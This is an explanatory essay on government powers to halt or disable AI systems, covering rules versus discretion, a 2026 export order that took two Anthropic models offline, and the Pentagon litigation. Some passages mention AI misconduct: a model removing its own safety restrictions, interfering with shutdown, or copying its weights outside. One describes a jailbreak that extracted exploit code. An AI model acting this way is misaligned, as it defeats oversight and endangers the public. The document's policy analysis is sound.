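# Fixed Rules or Official Discretion in Government Powers to Halt, Seize or Disable AI Systems

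## What it means to halt, seize or disable an AI system

Governments have begun to give officials the power to switch off AI systems that break the law or endanger the public. Under the European Union's AI Act, national regulators can pull a risky system from the market. In the US House of Representatives, a bill called the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a model after a serious incident. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department forced the AI company Anthropic to take two of its models offline. Some of these powers come with numbers and deadlines, while others require only "proportionate" or "appropriate" action. Lawmakers have to decide how much to fix in advance and how much to leave to the official's judgment.

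### What there is to switch off

An AI model gets nearly all of its behavior from its weights, the billions of numbers a developer sets by training the model on data. As Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Computing power, or compute, comes from specialized chips, often many thousands of them in a data center. Developers need it first to train the model and then to run it. Running the model is called inference.

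Most users reach a model through a hosted service and never handle its weights. The company keeps the weights on servers that it owns or rents, and those servers answer questions that users send over the internet. Some developers instead publish their weights for anyone to download, and the model can then run on machines that the developer knows nothing about.

An official who wants to stop a model can target the deployment, the weights or the compute. The deployment is the running service through which people use the model, and it is the easiest of the three to stop, at least when one company controls the servers. *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, as saying that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", since "you literally unplug a cable", but that doing the same globally would be almost impossible. An order against a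 deployment can also be partial, for example by requiring the company to block one customer's account, slow the service, disable a single capability or return to an earlier version of the model.

The effect of seizing a model's weights depends on how the company distributes the model. Rozenshtein points out that the weights of a hosted model never leave the company's servers. An export control on the weights alone would therefore not affect ordinary foreign users, who receive only answers, but it would restrict the company's own foreign employees, including some of the researchers who might fix the fault. If the developer has already published the model, seizing the developer's copy achieves even less, because everyone else who has a copy keeps it.

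The developer of an AI system may not own the compute it runs on. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) uses the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control over a given off switch, and notes that this may be neither the model's developer nor its owner. An official who wants chips disconnected may therefore have to send the order to a cloud company. The order could cover anything from one chip to a whole data center, and a broader order is likely to interrupt more unrelated work. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the US could currently cut the electricity to an escaped AI system both quickly and lawfully.

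### What the company loses

Orders to halt, seize or disable an AI system differ greatly for the company that receives them, mainly in what they take away and whether it can be restored. News coverage tends to call them all "kill switches".

| Order | What it does | What the company loses | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt order | Stops the company from offering or running the system, wholly or in part | Income and customers while the order lasts | Yes: the company restarts the service, though some customers may have left |
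| Recall | Takes back or disables systems that customers already have | The same, plus the systems in customers' hands | Mostly: the company can supply them again |
| Seizure | Gives the state control of weights or chips while ownership or guilt is still undecided | Possession | In law, yes: the state returns the property |
| Forfeiture | Transfers the property to the state for good | Ownership | No, unless the company wins on appeal |
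| Destruction order | Requires the deletion of the weights | The model itself | No: the company would have to train the model again |

*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act also distinguishes withdrawals from recalls. A withdrawal keeps a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while a recall retrieves a system from the organizations already using it, takes it out of service or disables it. For a hosted model, a recall has almost the same effect as a halt order, because disabling the service disables it for every customer at once. The difference matters when customers run copies on their own machines.

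Seizure and forfeiture are old powers that officials developed for things like cars, cash and houses. (In civil forfeiture, the government brings its case against the property itself and doesn't need to convict the owner.) These powers fit model weights badly because weights can be copied. Seizing chips deprives the company of them, much as seizing a car does, but a company that loses one copy of the weights can keep running the model from another. Seizing a copy therefore stops nothing unless the company must also give up or lock away all the others. Returning the weights may not undo the seizure either, since the state can keep a copy, and a rival or a foreign government might by then have stolen another from the state's storage.

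The House bill avoids most of this by leaving the weights where they are. A company that receives an emergency order must preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the automatic record of what the system did. Preserving them keeps the evidence for investigators and, unlike destroying them, allows the order to be reversed.

### Rules, standards and discretion

Legal scholars divide legal commands into rules and standards. A rule fixes its conditions in advance, so an outsider can predict when it applies. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, gives the example of a 65-mile-per-hour speed limit. A standard uses general terms, such as "drive safely", that someone has to interpret when a case comes up. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, describes the difference as one of timing, since lawmakers give a rule its content before people act and a standard gets its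 content afterwards.

Montana once regulated highway speed with a standard rather than a number. State law required drivers to go no faster than was "reasonable and proper" given conditions such as the traffic, the brakes and the road surface. In March 1996, a patrol officer ticketed Rudy Stanko for driving a nearly new Camaro at 85 miles per hour on a dry and almost empty road. The officer considered 85 unsafe there but gave no opinion on what speed would have been safe. The Montana Supreme Court later asked the state's attorney general how fast a careful driver in a sound car could go on a clear day and be sure of obeying the law. The attorney general could not give a number. "It will depend on an officer's discretion ultimately," he said, and there were about 190 officers on the road. In *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), the court struck down the speed clause as unconstitutionally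 vague.

Montana's later law, set out in the Legislature's *Speed restrictions*, combines fixed rules with a general standard. It sets numerical limits, such as 70 miles per hour by day and 65 by night on many highways, and still requires drivers below those limits to be "careful and prudent". Drivers can learn the maximum speed in advance, and the standard covers conditions such as fog and ice.

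For AI, a rule might require an official to halt any model whose unintended behavior has killed ten people, while a standard might require the official to halt any model that poses an "imminent threat". Stanko faced a criminal conviction for something he had already done, whereas a company under a halt order usually learns what it must stop before it faces a fine. But the company has the same trouble planning ahead, because if the law contains only the phrase "imminent threat", the company may not learn what the phrase covers until the order arrives.

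The House bill combines fixed rules with official discretion. One of its triggers is unintended conduct by an AI system that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage, but the response need only be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. Officials also have some discretion over the numbers. The bill covers systems whose developers used more than $100 million worth of compute, but the Secretary determines the market price used to calculate that amount and must update the definition every year by regulation.

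Discretion is an official's legal freedom to choose whether to act, against whom and how. It is often confused with vagueness, but an official can have discretion even when the trigger is exact. If the Secretary "may" issue an order after a tenth death, the Secretary may also decide not to. A vague trigger can also come with a duty that limits discretion. Under the European Commission's *Article 82*, a provision of the AI Act, a regulator that finds that a high-risk AI system (one in a sensitive field such as hiring or medicine) presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights "shall" require the operator to deal with it. "Presents a risk" is very broad, but once the regulator has made that finding, it must act.

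### Where discretion enters

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, criticize lawmakers who want kill switches for leaving unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when using them would be justified. These gaps are separate, and a hypothetical case under the House of Representatives bill shows how many there can be. Suppose a software firm builds a product on another company's hosted model, and a hospital chain uses the product to manage its drug orders. The model then removes one of its own safety restrictions without anyone's permission. Nobody has been harmed so far.

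The Secretary must first decide whether the incident meets the trigger, meaning the facts or findings that must exist before an order may be issued. Under the bill, a "loss-of-control scenario" is sufficient. This includes a model that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by altering safety restrictions without authorization, even if it causes no death or damage. But it may be unclear what goal the model was pursuing, or whether it had one, so one official could see a loss of control in the same logs where another saw an ordinary software fault.

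If the trigger is met, the Secretary has to choose a target. The bill applies to companies that operate a large model and to companies that build one into their own systems, provided they offer it to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. So the order might go to the developer or, if the software firm meets the revenue threshold, to that firm. The Secretary has even more choice over the remedy. Suspending the hospital chain's account would affect one customer, while shutting down the model would affect everybody who uses it, quite possibly including other hospitals. A Secretary could defend either as proportionate, depending on how likely a repetition seemed.

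The bill sets no deadline for the Secretary, who could issue an order on the first night's evidence or after weeks of investigation. Hall observes that the people in charge may have to decide before they have all the information, and a law can push them towards haste or delay. The EU's ordinary procedure, in Article 79 of the AI Act, is slow. A regulator with sufficient reason to suspect a risk evaluates the system. If the system breaks the Act's requirements, the operator gets at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it, and the regulator imposes provisional restrictions only if the operator fails to act. This is probably fast enough for a faulty hiring tool but would be very slow for the drug orders.

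How an order ends gets the least attention. The House bill allows the company to ask the Secretary to reconsider and to go to court, but it sets no date or condition for ending an order. Even if the developer repairs the fault within a week, the Secretary decides whether the repair is good enough, and can keep the model offline by not deciding. Counting the numbers in a trigger is therefore a poor way to measure how tightly a law binds anyone, since a company that knows exactly what will get its model switched off may still have no idea how to get it restored. An expiry clause, which ends an order after a set time unless the official renews it, would put the burden of acting on the official.

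### Non-compliance and danger

So far the cases have involved a system that misbehaved. Officials may also want to act because a company has failed in a legal duty, say by missing a report or skipping a required test. Such a failure is called non-compliance, whereas danger means that the system is doing harm now or is about to.

The AI Act provides for systems that break its rules without being risky and for risky systems that comply with them. The European Commission's *Article 83* lists seven formal failings, including a missing CE mark (the label by which a maker declares that a product meets EU requirements), a missing entry in the EU's database and unavailable technical documentation. A system with any of these failings may work perfectly well, so the regulator gives the provider time to fix the problem and restricts or recalls the system only if the failing persists. Under Article 82,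 if a system meets every requirement of the Act but still poses a risk, the operator has to remove that risk.

The House bill also treats failing to report an incident separately from the incident itself. A company has 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. If it misses the deadline, the Secretary can fine it up to $2 million a day, after notice and a chance for a hearing. An incident also exposes the company to an emergency order, which takes effect without a prior hearing and carries fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying it. But "sabotage of, or interference with" a lawful shutdown instruction counts as an incident too, and the wording is not limited to sabotage by the AI system, so a company that obstructed an instruction could apparently trigger the emergency power.

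There are good reasons to keep the non-compliance and danger tracks separate. A fixed rule suits non-compliance because the facts are mostly yes-or-no, such as whether the company filed a report, and there is normally time for a hearing. Danger has to be estimated. Article 3 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and early in an incident an official may know neither precisely. A single power for both would probably fit one of them badly. If any breach justifies a shutdown, officials can threaten a company's whole business over a late form, but if they must prove a breach first, they can't stop a fully compliant system from doing damage. The Montana Supreme Court drew a comparable line for drivers when it held that the state could not punish Stanko for speed alone under such a vague law but could still punish people who endangered others under its reckless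 and careless driving laws.

A skipped safety test is hard to classify. It is formally a compliance failure, like a missing label, but without the test an official can't tell whether the model is also dangerous. A fine wouldn't resolve that uncertainty, and a full shutdown may punish a company whose model is harmless. An order to run the test within days, followed by a halt if the company refuses, would at least help the official find out whether the model is dangerous.

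## The 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department had only days to decide how dangerous a new Anthropic model was. The United States had no statute written for halting AI models, so the department used its power over exports, and Anthropic took the model offline for nineteen days. Earlier that year the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and two federal courts have since issued opposing rulings on that label.

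### From voluntary review to a shutdown

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that invited AI developers to show the government their most advanced models before release. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says the review would last up to 30 days and focus mainly on a model's cyberattack abilities, and notes that the order expressly creates no mandatory license or permit. Agencies had until August 1 to work out the details, and the National Security Agency was to run classified tests to decide which models the order covered. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) objects that companies can't plan around a threshold they aren't allowed to see.

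Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week later, on June 9. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had heavy safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive cybersecurity work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

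Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

The government learned of Amazon's report. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the administration then spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate and turned to export controls only as "a last resort", the Atlantic Council reports. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Commerce reportedly gave it 90 minutes to comply.

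Anthropic says that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. The company disabled both models for every customer that evening. Amazon's cloud unit said late on Friday that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", the British broadcaster LBC reported. The order was act-first, meaning that it took effect before Anthropic had a hearing.

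### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were American. It says it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States. The order took effect at once, so Anthropic had to comply the same evening, and its only safe option was to switch both models off for everyone.

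According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, presumably to comply. With a few weeks' notice, it might therefore have kept some US customers online. The short deadline turned a partial halt order into a total one. It is unclear whether Commerce foresaw this. Officials may have wanted a full shutdown and chosen the legal tool that came closest, or they may have assumed that an AI company knows who its users are.

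### The export rules behind the letter

Commerce did not announce the legal basis for its letter, so Rozenshtein inferred the most likely one from Anthropic's description. He has filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its litigation with the Pentagon, but he considers the export theory plausible on its face.

The theory starts with the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations. These regulations cover intangible "technology" as well as physical goods. Under their "deemed-export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. That would explain why the letter covered Anthropic's foreign staff.

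A new export control would normally go through rulemaking, in which the bureau publishes a proposal and invites comments. The bureau can avoid that delay by sending an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on one company immediately. It has used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, and HSF Kramer reports that the chipmaker Nvidia received some as recently as 2025. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes what Commerce later dropped as a "licence requirement", which is consistent with such a letter. These letters give officials a great deal of discretion. Officials choose the company, the product and the timing, and they don't have to send a letter to a competitor whose product does the same thing.

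It is much less certain that someone abroad who types a question into Fable 5 receives an export. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known use of export controls of this kind, so there was no precedent to settle the point. The weights are the clearest case of "technology", but users of a hosted model receive only its answers. The regulations define technology as information necessary for the "development" or "use" of controlled items, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably includes some answers, such as those that help an adversary carry out a cyberattack. But most of what people ask a chatbot has nothing to do with controlled items. To justify a ban on all foreign access, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest, and Anthropic disputes that they were.

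Commerce could also treat access to the running model as the export, but export controls have not traditionally applied when foreigners use American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the controls to remote access. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law doesn't cover such access. The bill is decent evidence for that, though legislators sometimes pass a bill only to settle a doubt about existing law.

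The Atlantic Council also objects that export controls normally target a defined end use, such as developing a weapon, whereas this order removed a whole service from a whole class of people. Anthropic never made any of these arguments in court. One of its customers, Legion, a legal-technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government in June over its lost access.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

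Both sides agree that the jailbreak worked. They disagree about how serious it was and about how Anthropic behaved when officials raised it.

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, publicly gave the government's version. As Rozenshtein quotes him, a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, but the company refused and "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

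Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the flaws found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak would unlock a wide range of cyberattack skills, but Anthropic said no tester had yet found one for Fable 5. It argued that probably no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak, so recalling models over them would stop nearly all new releases in the industry. The Atlantic Council reports that more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter that the demonstration hadn't shown Fable 5 to be uniquely dangerous.

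Two weeks later, Anthropic reported that in its tests several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit code. This is the most specific evidence either side has made public. But it comes from the company with the most to lose, and it covers only the examples in Amazon's report, so it doesn't show how much more a determined attacker could have done with the technique. Anthropic's first statement had mentioned the minor flaws but not the exploit code. The company didn't respond in either statement to the charge that it had refused to act.

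The Commerce Department's own testers may not have shared its alarm. Anthropic says that researchers at the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models, tested the safeguards from before and after the incident and agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong.

Sacks and Anthropic disagreed partly about how to measure the danger. Sacks looked at what Fable 5 did once jailbroken, while Anthropic looked at what it added to the tools attackers already had. Both tests are reasonable, but they give different answers for the same demonstration. Commerce had not published criteria for halting a model, so Anthropic could not have known in advance which test officials would apply.

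### Nineteen days of private negotiation

Anthropic complied and negotiated. On June 26 the government allowed some US organizations to use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 the Commerce Department lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

The technical fix was fairly modest. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens what users ask and what the model produces. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

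The other conditions went well beyond the jailbreak. According to the Atlantic Council, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the letter lifting the controls that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 would stay restricted to approved US organizations. Anthropic's own published list of commitments includes early government access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. The company also promised dedicated staff and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research.

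A compute allocation has no obvious connection to a jailbreak that a new classifier had already blocked. Anthropic says its list combines existing work with new proposals, and nobody has disclosed which items, if any, the government demanded. But the company's newest models were offline and the order had no published end condition, so Anthropic had a strong incentive to offer more than the repair required. The Atlantic Council calls such an order an "open-ended bargaining chip" and proposes an expiry clause. Commerce usually explains its export restrictions in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It settled this one privately, so the next company has no guide to what would satisfy the department.

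The episode also made the "voluntary" review in the June 2 order harder to refuse. Developers can still decline it on paper, but HSF Kramer doubts that many will feel free to after seeing what Commerce did ten days later. The firm also cites reports that the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and start with a limited group of approved organizations. The government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. Favoritism could explain why only Anthropic received an order, but it could also be that OpenAI agreed to the request and officials didn't need one.

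### The Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label

People readily suspected favoritism because the administration and Anthropic had been fighting since the winter. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services. The court found these threats hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

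On February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designations followed on March 3. They exclude Anthropic from defense contracts but leave everyone else free to use Claude, so they are not halt orders. They still show how courts treat an official who applies a broadly worded security power to a company he is quarreling with.

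Hegseth relied on two statutes, so the dispute went to two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation in March and ruled against the government on August 27. She found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, failed to give it proper advance notice and exceeded their authority under the statute.

According to her ruling, the government's entire rationale was a four-page memo that officials wrote after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. The government mainly feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic could not do this. The company has no access to a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and any replacement must first pass the Pentagon's tests. Anthropic could easily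 have explained this, but it learned of the factual basis for the designation only through the lawsuit.

The government fell back on an argument about trust. Its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, had already told the appeals court in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). Thayer, who supported the Pentagon in the appeals court, made a similar case against Lin's decision in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), arguing that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but a weaker reason to label the company a threat.

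The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reviewed the designation under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it refused to suspend the designation during the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during an active conflict. On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

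The case depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". Congress defined a supply chain risk as the risk that someone will sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that the whole list implies bad intent. The majority read "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", with no motive required, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains. On that reading, a supplier that openly enforces restrictions in its contract can be a supply chain risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant "nefarious actors" who work by deception. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, agrees with her. Frazier also agrees with her in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), and thinks the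 majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words supported the opposite reading.

Here a standard got its content after the event, as Kaplow described. When Anthropic wrote its usage policy, it could hardly have predicted that a court would treat a refusal to license two uses as a form of manipulation. The two courts interpreted different statutes, so their rulings don't strictly contradict each other. But they also differed in how willing they were to second-guess a cabinet secretary on national security, which a company can't plan around either.

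On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would grant it. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favored the executive.

### What a lawsuit brought out and a negotiation did not

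Lin's finding of retaliation concerned Trump, Hegseth and the agencies that carried out their instructions in February and March. It doesn't prove that Commerce acted from the same motive in June. Hegseth celebrated the export order, but Commerce had a testing agreement with Anthropic and had received a specific report from Amazon. Without a published trigger to compare the order against, outsiders can't easily tell whether the decision was vindictive or honest but hasty.

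The Pentagon lawsuit forced the government to disclose its reasons, and the main one turned out to be wrong. The evidence for the export order has never been tested in a similar way. Anthropic may well have been sensible to settle, since it had Fable 5 back in nineteen days, while the Pentagon litigation is now in its ninth month. But a company losing customers every day will often prefer a quick settlement, and then nobody outside the negotiation learns whether officials were right.

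Both disputes are between the same company and the same administration, which were on unusually bad terms, so they are poor evidence of how officials generally use such powers. A government with published triggers might have issued the same order on June 12. If Sacks is right about the jailbreak, officials used their discretion to stop a dangerous product within hours, under a law not written with AI models in mind.

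## The case for rules and the case for discretion

The Commerce Department could act against Fable 5 within hours because export law left almost everything to its judgment. Economists and legal scholars were debating such discretion long before AI models existed. They were mostly concerned with other subjects, such as central planning, inflation and policing, so some of their arguments apply to AI better than others.

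### Knowing the rules in advance

In *The Road to Serfdom*, a book against central economic planning, the economist Hayek (1944) argued that a free government acts under "rules fixed and announced beforehand", so that people can foresee how officials will use their power and plan accordingly. He compared general rules to signposts, and discretionary orders to telling people which road to take.

His economic reason was that people know their own circumstances better than the state does, but can't use that knowledge if they can't predict what the state will do. For example, a developer about to spend a year training a model would want to know what could lead the state to shut it down. His moral reason was that an official who knows exactly whom a decision will help and hurt has to take sides, whereas a legislator writing a general rule for unknown future cases does not.

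Hayek argued that passing a statute does not solve the problem, because if the law lets a board do as it pleases, the board's actions are all legal but still unpredictable. By that measure, an act of Congress that authorized "appropriate" action against dangerous AI would be little improvement on the June letter.

Parts of Hayek's argument for fixed rules fit AI badly. He thought that applying a rule without exception often matters more than the rule's content, as with which side of the road people drive on. Either side is safe if everyone uses it. But if legislators choose the wrong trigger for a shutdown, officials will consistently stop harmless systems and leave dangerous ones running. It is also hard to write a rule without knowing whom it will affect, because so few companies train the largest models that legislators can probably name every company above a threshold of $100 million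 of compute.

### Policies that nobody believes

Hayek distrusted planners, but Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, also favored rules while assuming that officials are well informed and want what society wants. In their example, a government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain, and announces that it will never pay for levees. Once the houses exist, though, protecting them is the sensible thing to do. People expect this, so they build the houses, and the army's engineers then build the levees. A law against building on the flood plain would have prevented both the houses and the levees.

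In the formal version, people act in the first period and the government sets policy in the second. An official choosing policy in the second period treats people's actions as settled and picks the best response to them. But people chose those actions partly by predicting the policy, and the official's calculation leaves out that effect. Unless the expected policy has no effect on people's actions, or those actions make no difference to society's welfare, a policy fixed in advance would have done better. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the problem Kydland and Prescott found arises even when all households are identical, which makes it less obvious than the complaint against a greedy despot.

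An AI company's customers are like the houses on the flood plain. Suppose an official is allowed but not required to shut down any model that fails a safety test, and a company gets its model into hospitals and payment systems before anyone runs the test. If the model then fails, a shutdown would hurt so many people that a conscientious official may well leave it running. Companies that expect this have a reason to become indispensable quickly and less reason to spend money on safety. A law that required the official to act would remove this incentive, provided companies believed that Congress wouldn't amend it under pressure.

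Officials can also be too harsh after the fact. Kydland and Prescott suspected that oil companies were holding back investment in new sources because they expected price controls later. Taxing away "excessive" profits can't change past investments, but it discourages new ones. Similarly, once an AI company has paid for training, an official can demand concessions for letting the model run. After Anthropic's promise of compute for government research, whoever suggested it, the next developer may expect to bear a similar cost.

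Kydland and Prescott wanted rules to be simple, so that everyone could see when an official broke them, and rule changes to be slow "in all but emergency situations". Officials will describe nearly every halt order as an emergency, so the argument for rules applies better to what officials can settle beforehand, such as what follows a failed test or how an order ends, than to how they respond to a surprise.

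### Unequal treatment

The legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis worried more about selectively lenient officials than about harsh ones. An official who can let an offender off without giving reasons can let off friends and pursue everybody else. Davis devoted a chapter of *Discretionary Justice* (1969) to such selective enforcement. It is hard to challenge because those let off don't complain and those pursued usually did break the law.

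Davis wrote that an official has discretion whenever the "effective limits on his power" leave a choice among courses of action. Because only effective limits count, a police officer with no legal right to ignore an offense still has discretion to do so if nobody checks. Silkenat thinks this definition may describe prosecutors' real power better than definitions based on what the law authorizes.

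Econlib's *Fewer Rules, Better People* discusses a book by Barry Lam, who defends discretion and divides it into two kinds. Interpretive discretion is deciding whether a law applies to a case, and selective discretion is deciding whether to enforce it. The suspicion of favoritism over the June order concerned selective discretion. A more exact trigger would not have removed it, but a duty to treat similar models alike might have.

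Davis wanted to keep discretion but confine it within boundaries, structure how officials use it (for example, by having them publish their criteria and reasons), and check it through review by someone else. Much of this takes no time in an emergency, because an official can halt a model within the hour and publish the reasons a week later.

Halt orders still need these safeguards, even though the shutdown of a famous model is front-page news and most police decisions go unseen. A decision to leave a model running is as invisible to the public as an officer's decision not to write a ticket. Most of the evidence on how often officials abuse such powers comes from civil forfeiture.

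### Cases that no drafter foresees

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) why drafters can't settle everything in advance. He imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It plainly covers cars, but it may or may not cover bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Drafters can't foresee every combination of facts, and they haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't imagine. Whoever wrote the park rule wanted peace and quiet but had never weighed that against a child's enjoyment of a toy car, so someone has to make that choice when the case arises.

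A legislature that sets a trigger at ten deaths has decided what to do about the disasters it had in mind, but not about a model that has copied its own weights to an outside server without hurting anyone. An official applying the rule literally would have to wait. Hart accepted that people also need rules they can apply without asking an official, and he thought every legal system compromises between that need and the need to leave some questions for officials to decide when a case arises.

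Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes the same problem from inside an AI company in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). If a company gives itself a fixed list of safety requirements for future models, he writes, requirements that matter very little may end up taking 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out to be missing from the list. He says Anthropic has seen this several times with its own voluntary safety policies. The 95% sounds like an illustration rather than a measurement, and any company has an interest in facing fewer fixed requirements. But Anthropic wrote these lists for itself and could revise them at will, whereas legislation is much harder to revise.

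### How often the question comes up

Kaplow compared rules and standards by their costs. Rules usually cost more to write, because lawmakers have to work out the content in advance, while standards cost more to use, because companies, officials and judges have to do so each time. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule would cost $10 million more to write than a standard and save $500,000 in legal advice and argument each time someone applied it. The rule would pay for itself after 20 uses. Rules therefore do best when cases are frequent and alike. When cases are rare and varied, lawmakers writing rules spend most of their effort on situations that never occur.

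Kaplow also separates this question from how detailed a law is. A rule can have many conditions and exceptions and still be fixed in advance, so the complaint people often make, that rules cover cases they shouldn't and miss cases they should, applies mostly to simple rules.

Some features of dangerous AI seem to favor standards over fixed rules. Few incidents so far have led a government to consider a shutdown, and the next one may have little in common with a jailbreak that exposed software flaws. The technology also changes quickly, so a rule may be out of date before it has been applied many times.

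A count of how often the law is used should include every time a developer asks whether its next model could get an order, as well as actual shutdowns. Developers release new models many times a year, and these decisions resemble one another much more than emergencies do, since they mostly involve the same tests for the same few dangers. Kaplow's argument therefore favors rules for what a developer must do before release, and standards for emergencies that nobody predicted. If lawmakers write only a standard for emergencies, developers have to guess what the law requires before release.

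### When stopping a system is worth the cost

Both legislators and officials have to decide how much evidence of danger is enough to justify stopping a system, and simple arithmetic helps. Let C be the loss caused by stopping the system, L the loss that stopping it would prevent, and p the probability that L would occur if the system kept running. Stopping causes the loss C for certain, while leaving the system running causes a loss of p × L on average. Stopping is therefore worthwhile when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L.

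If a halt costs $20 million and would prevent a loss of $1 billion, the break-even probability is 2%. An official who thinks there is only a 3% chance of disaster should still stop the system, even though 97 such orders in 100 will look like mistakes afterwards. A cheaper order needs less evidence. If blocking one customer's account would prevent the same loss and cost $200,000, the break-even probability would be 0.02%. If an order works only half the time, the break-even probability doubles, because the order prevents only half of the expected loss.

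L covers only the losses that the order would prevent. If attackers could have obtained the same exploit code from other models, as Anthropic's tests suggested, halting Fable 5 would have prevented little, however dangerous the code was. Anthropic's measure of danger, which counted only what the model added, is therefore better than David Sacks's for deciding on a halt order, though Anthropic could still have had its facts wrong.

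Legislators who write a rule apply this test once, when they choose the trigger, while an official with discretion applies it case by case, with more information but also more opportunity to cheat. In an emergency nobody knows p, and two honest experts' estimates of it could easily differ by a factor of ten.

### One hundred invented cases

An invented example shows how much cheating would make discretion worse than a rule. Suppose there are 100 AI systems, 5 of them dangerous, with L at $1 billion and C at $20 million as before. If nobody stops any of them, the losses total $5 billion.

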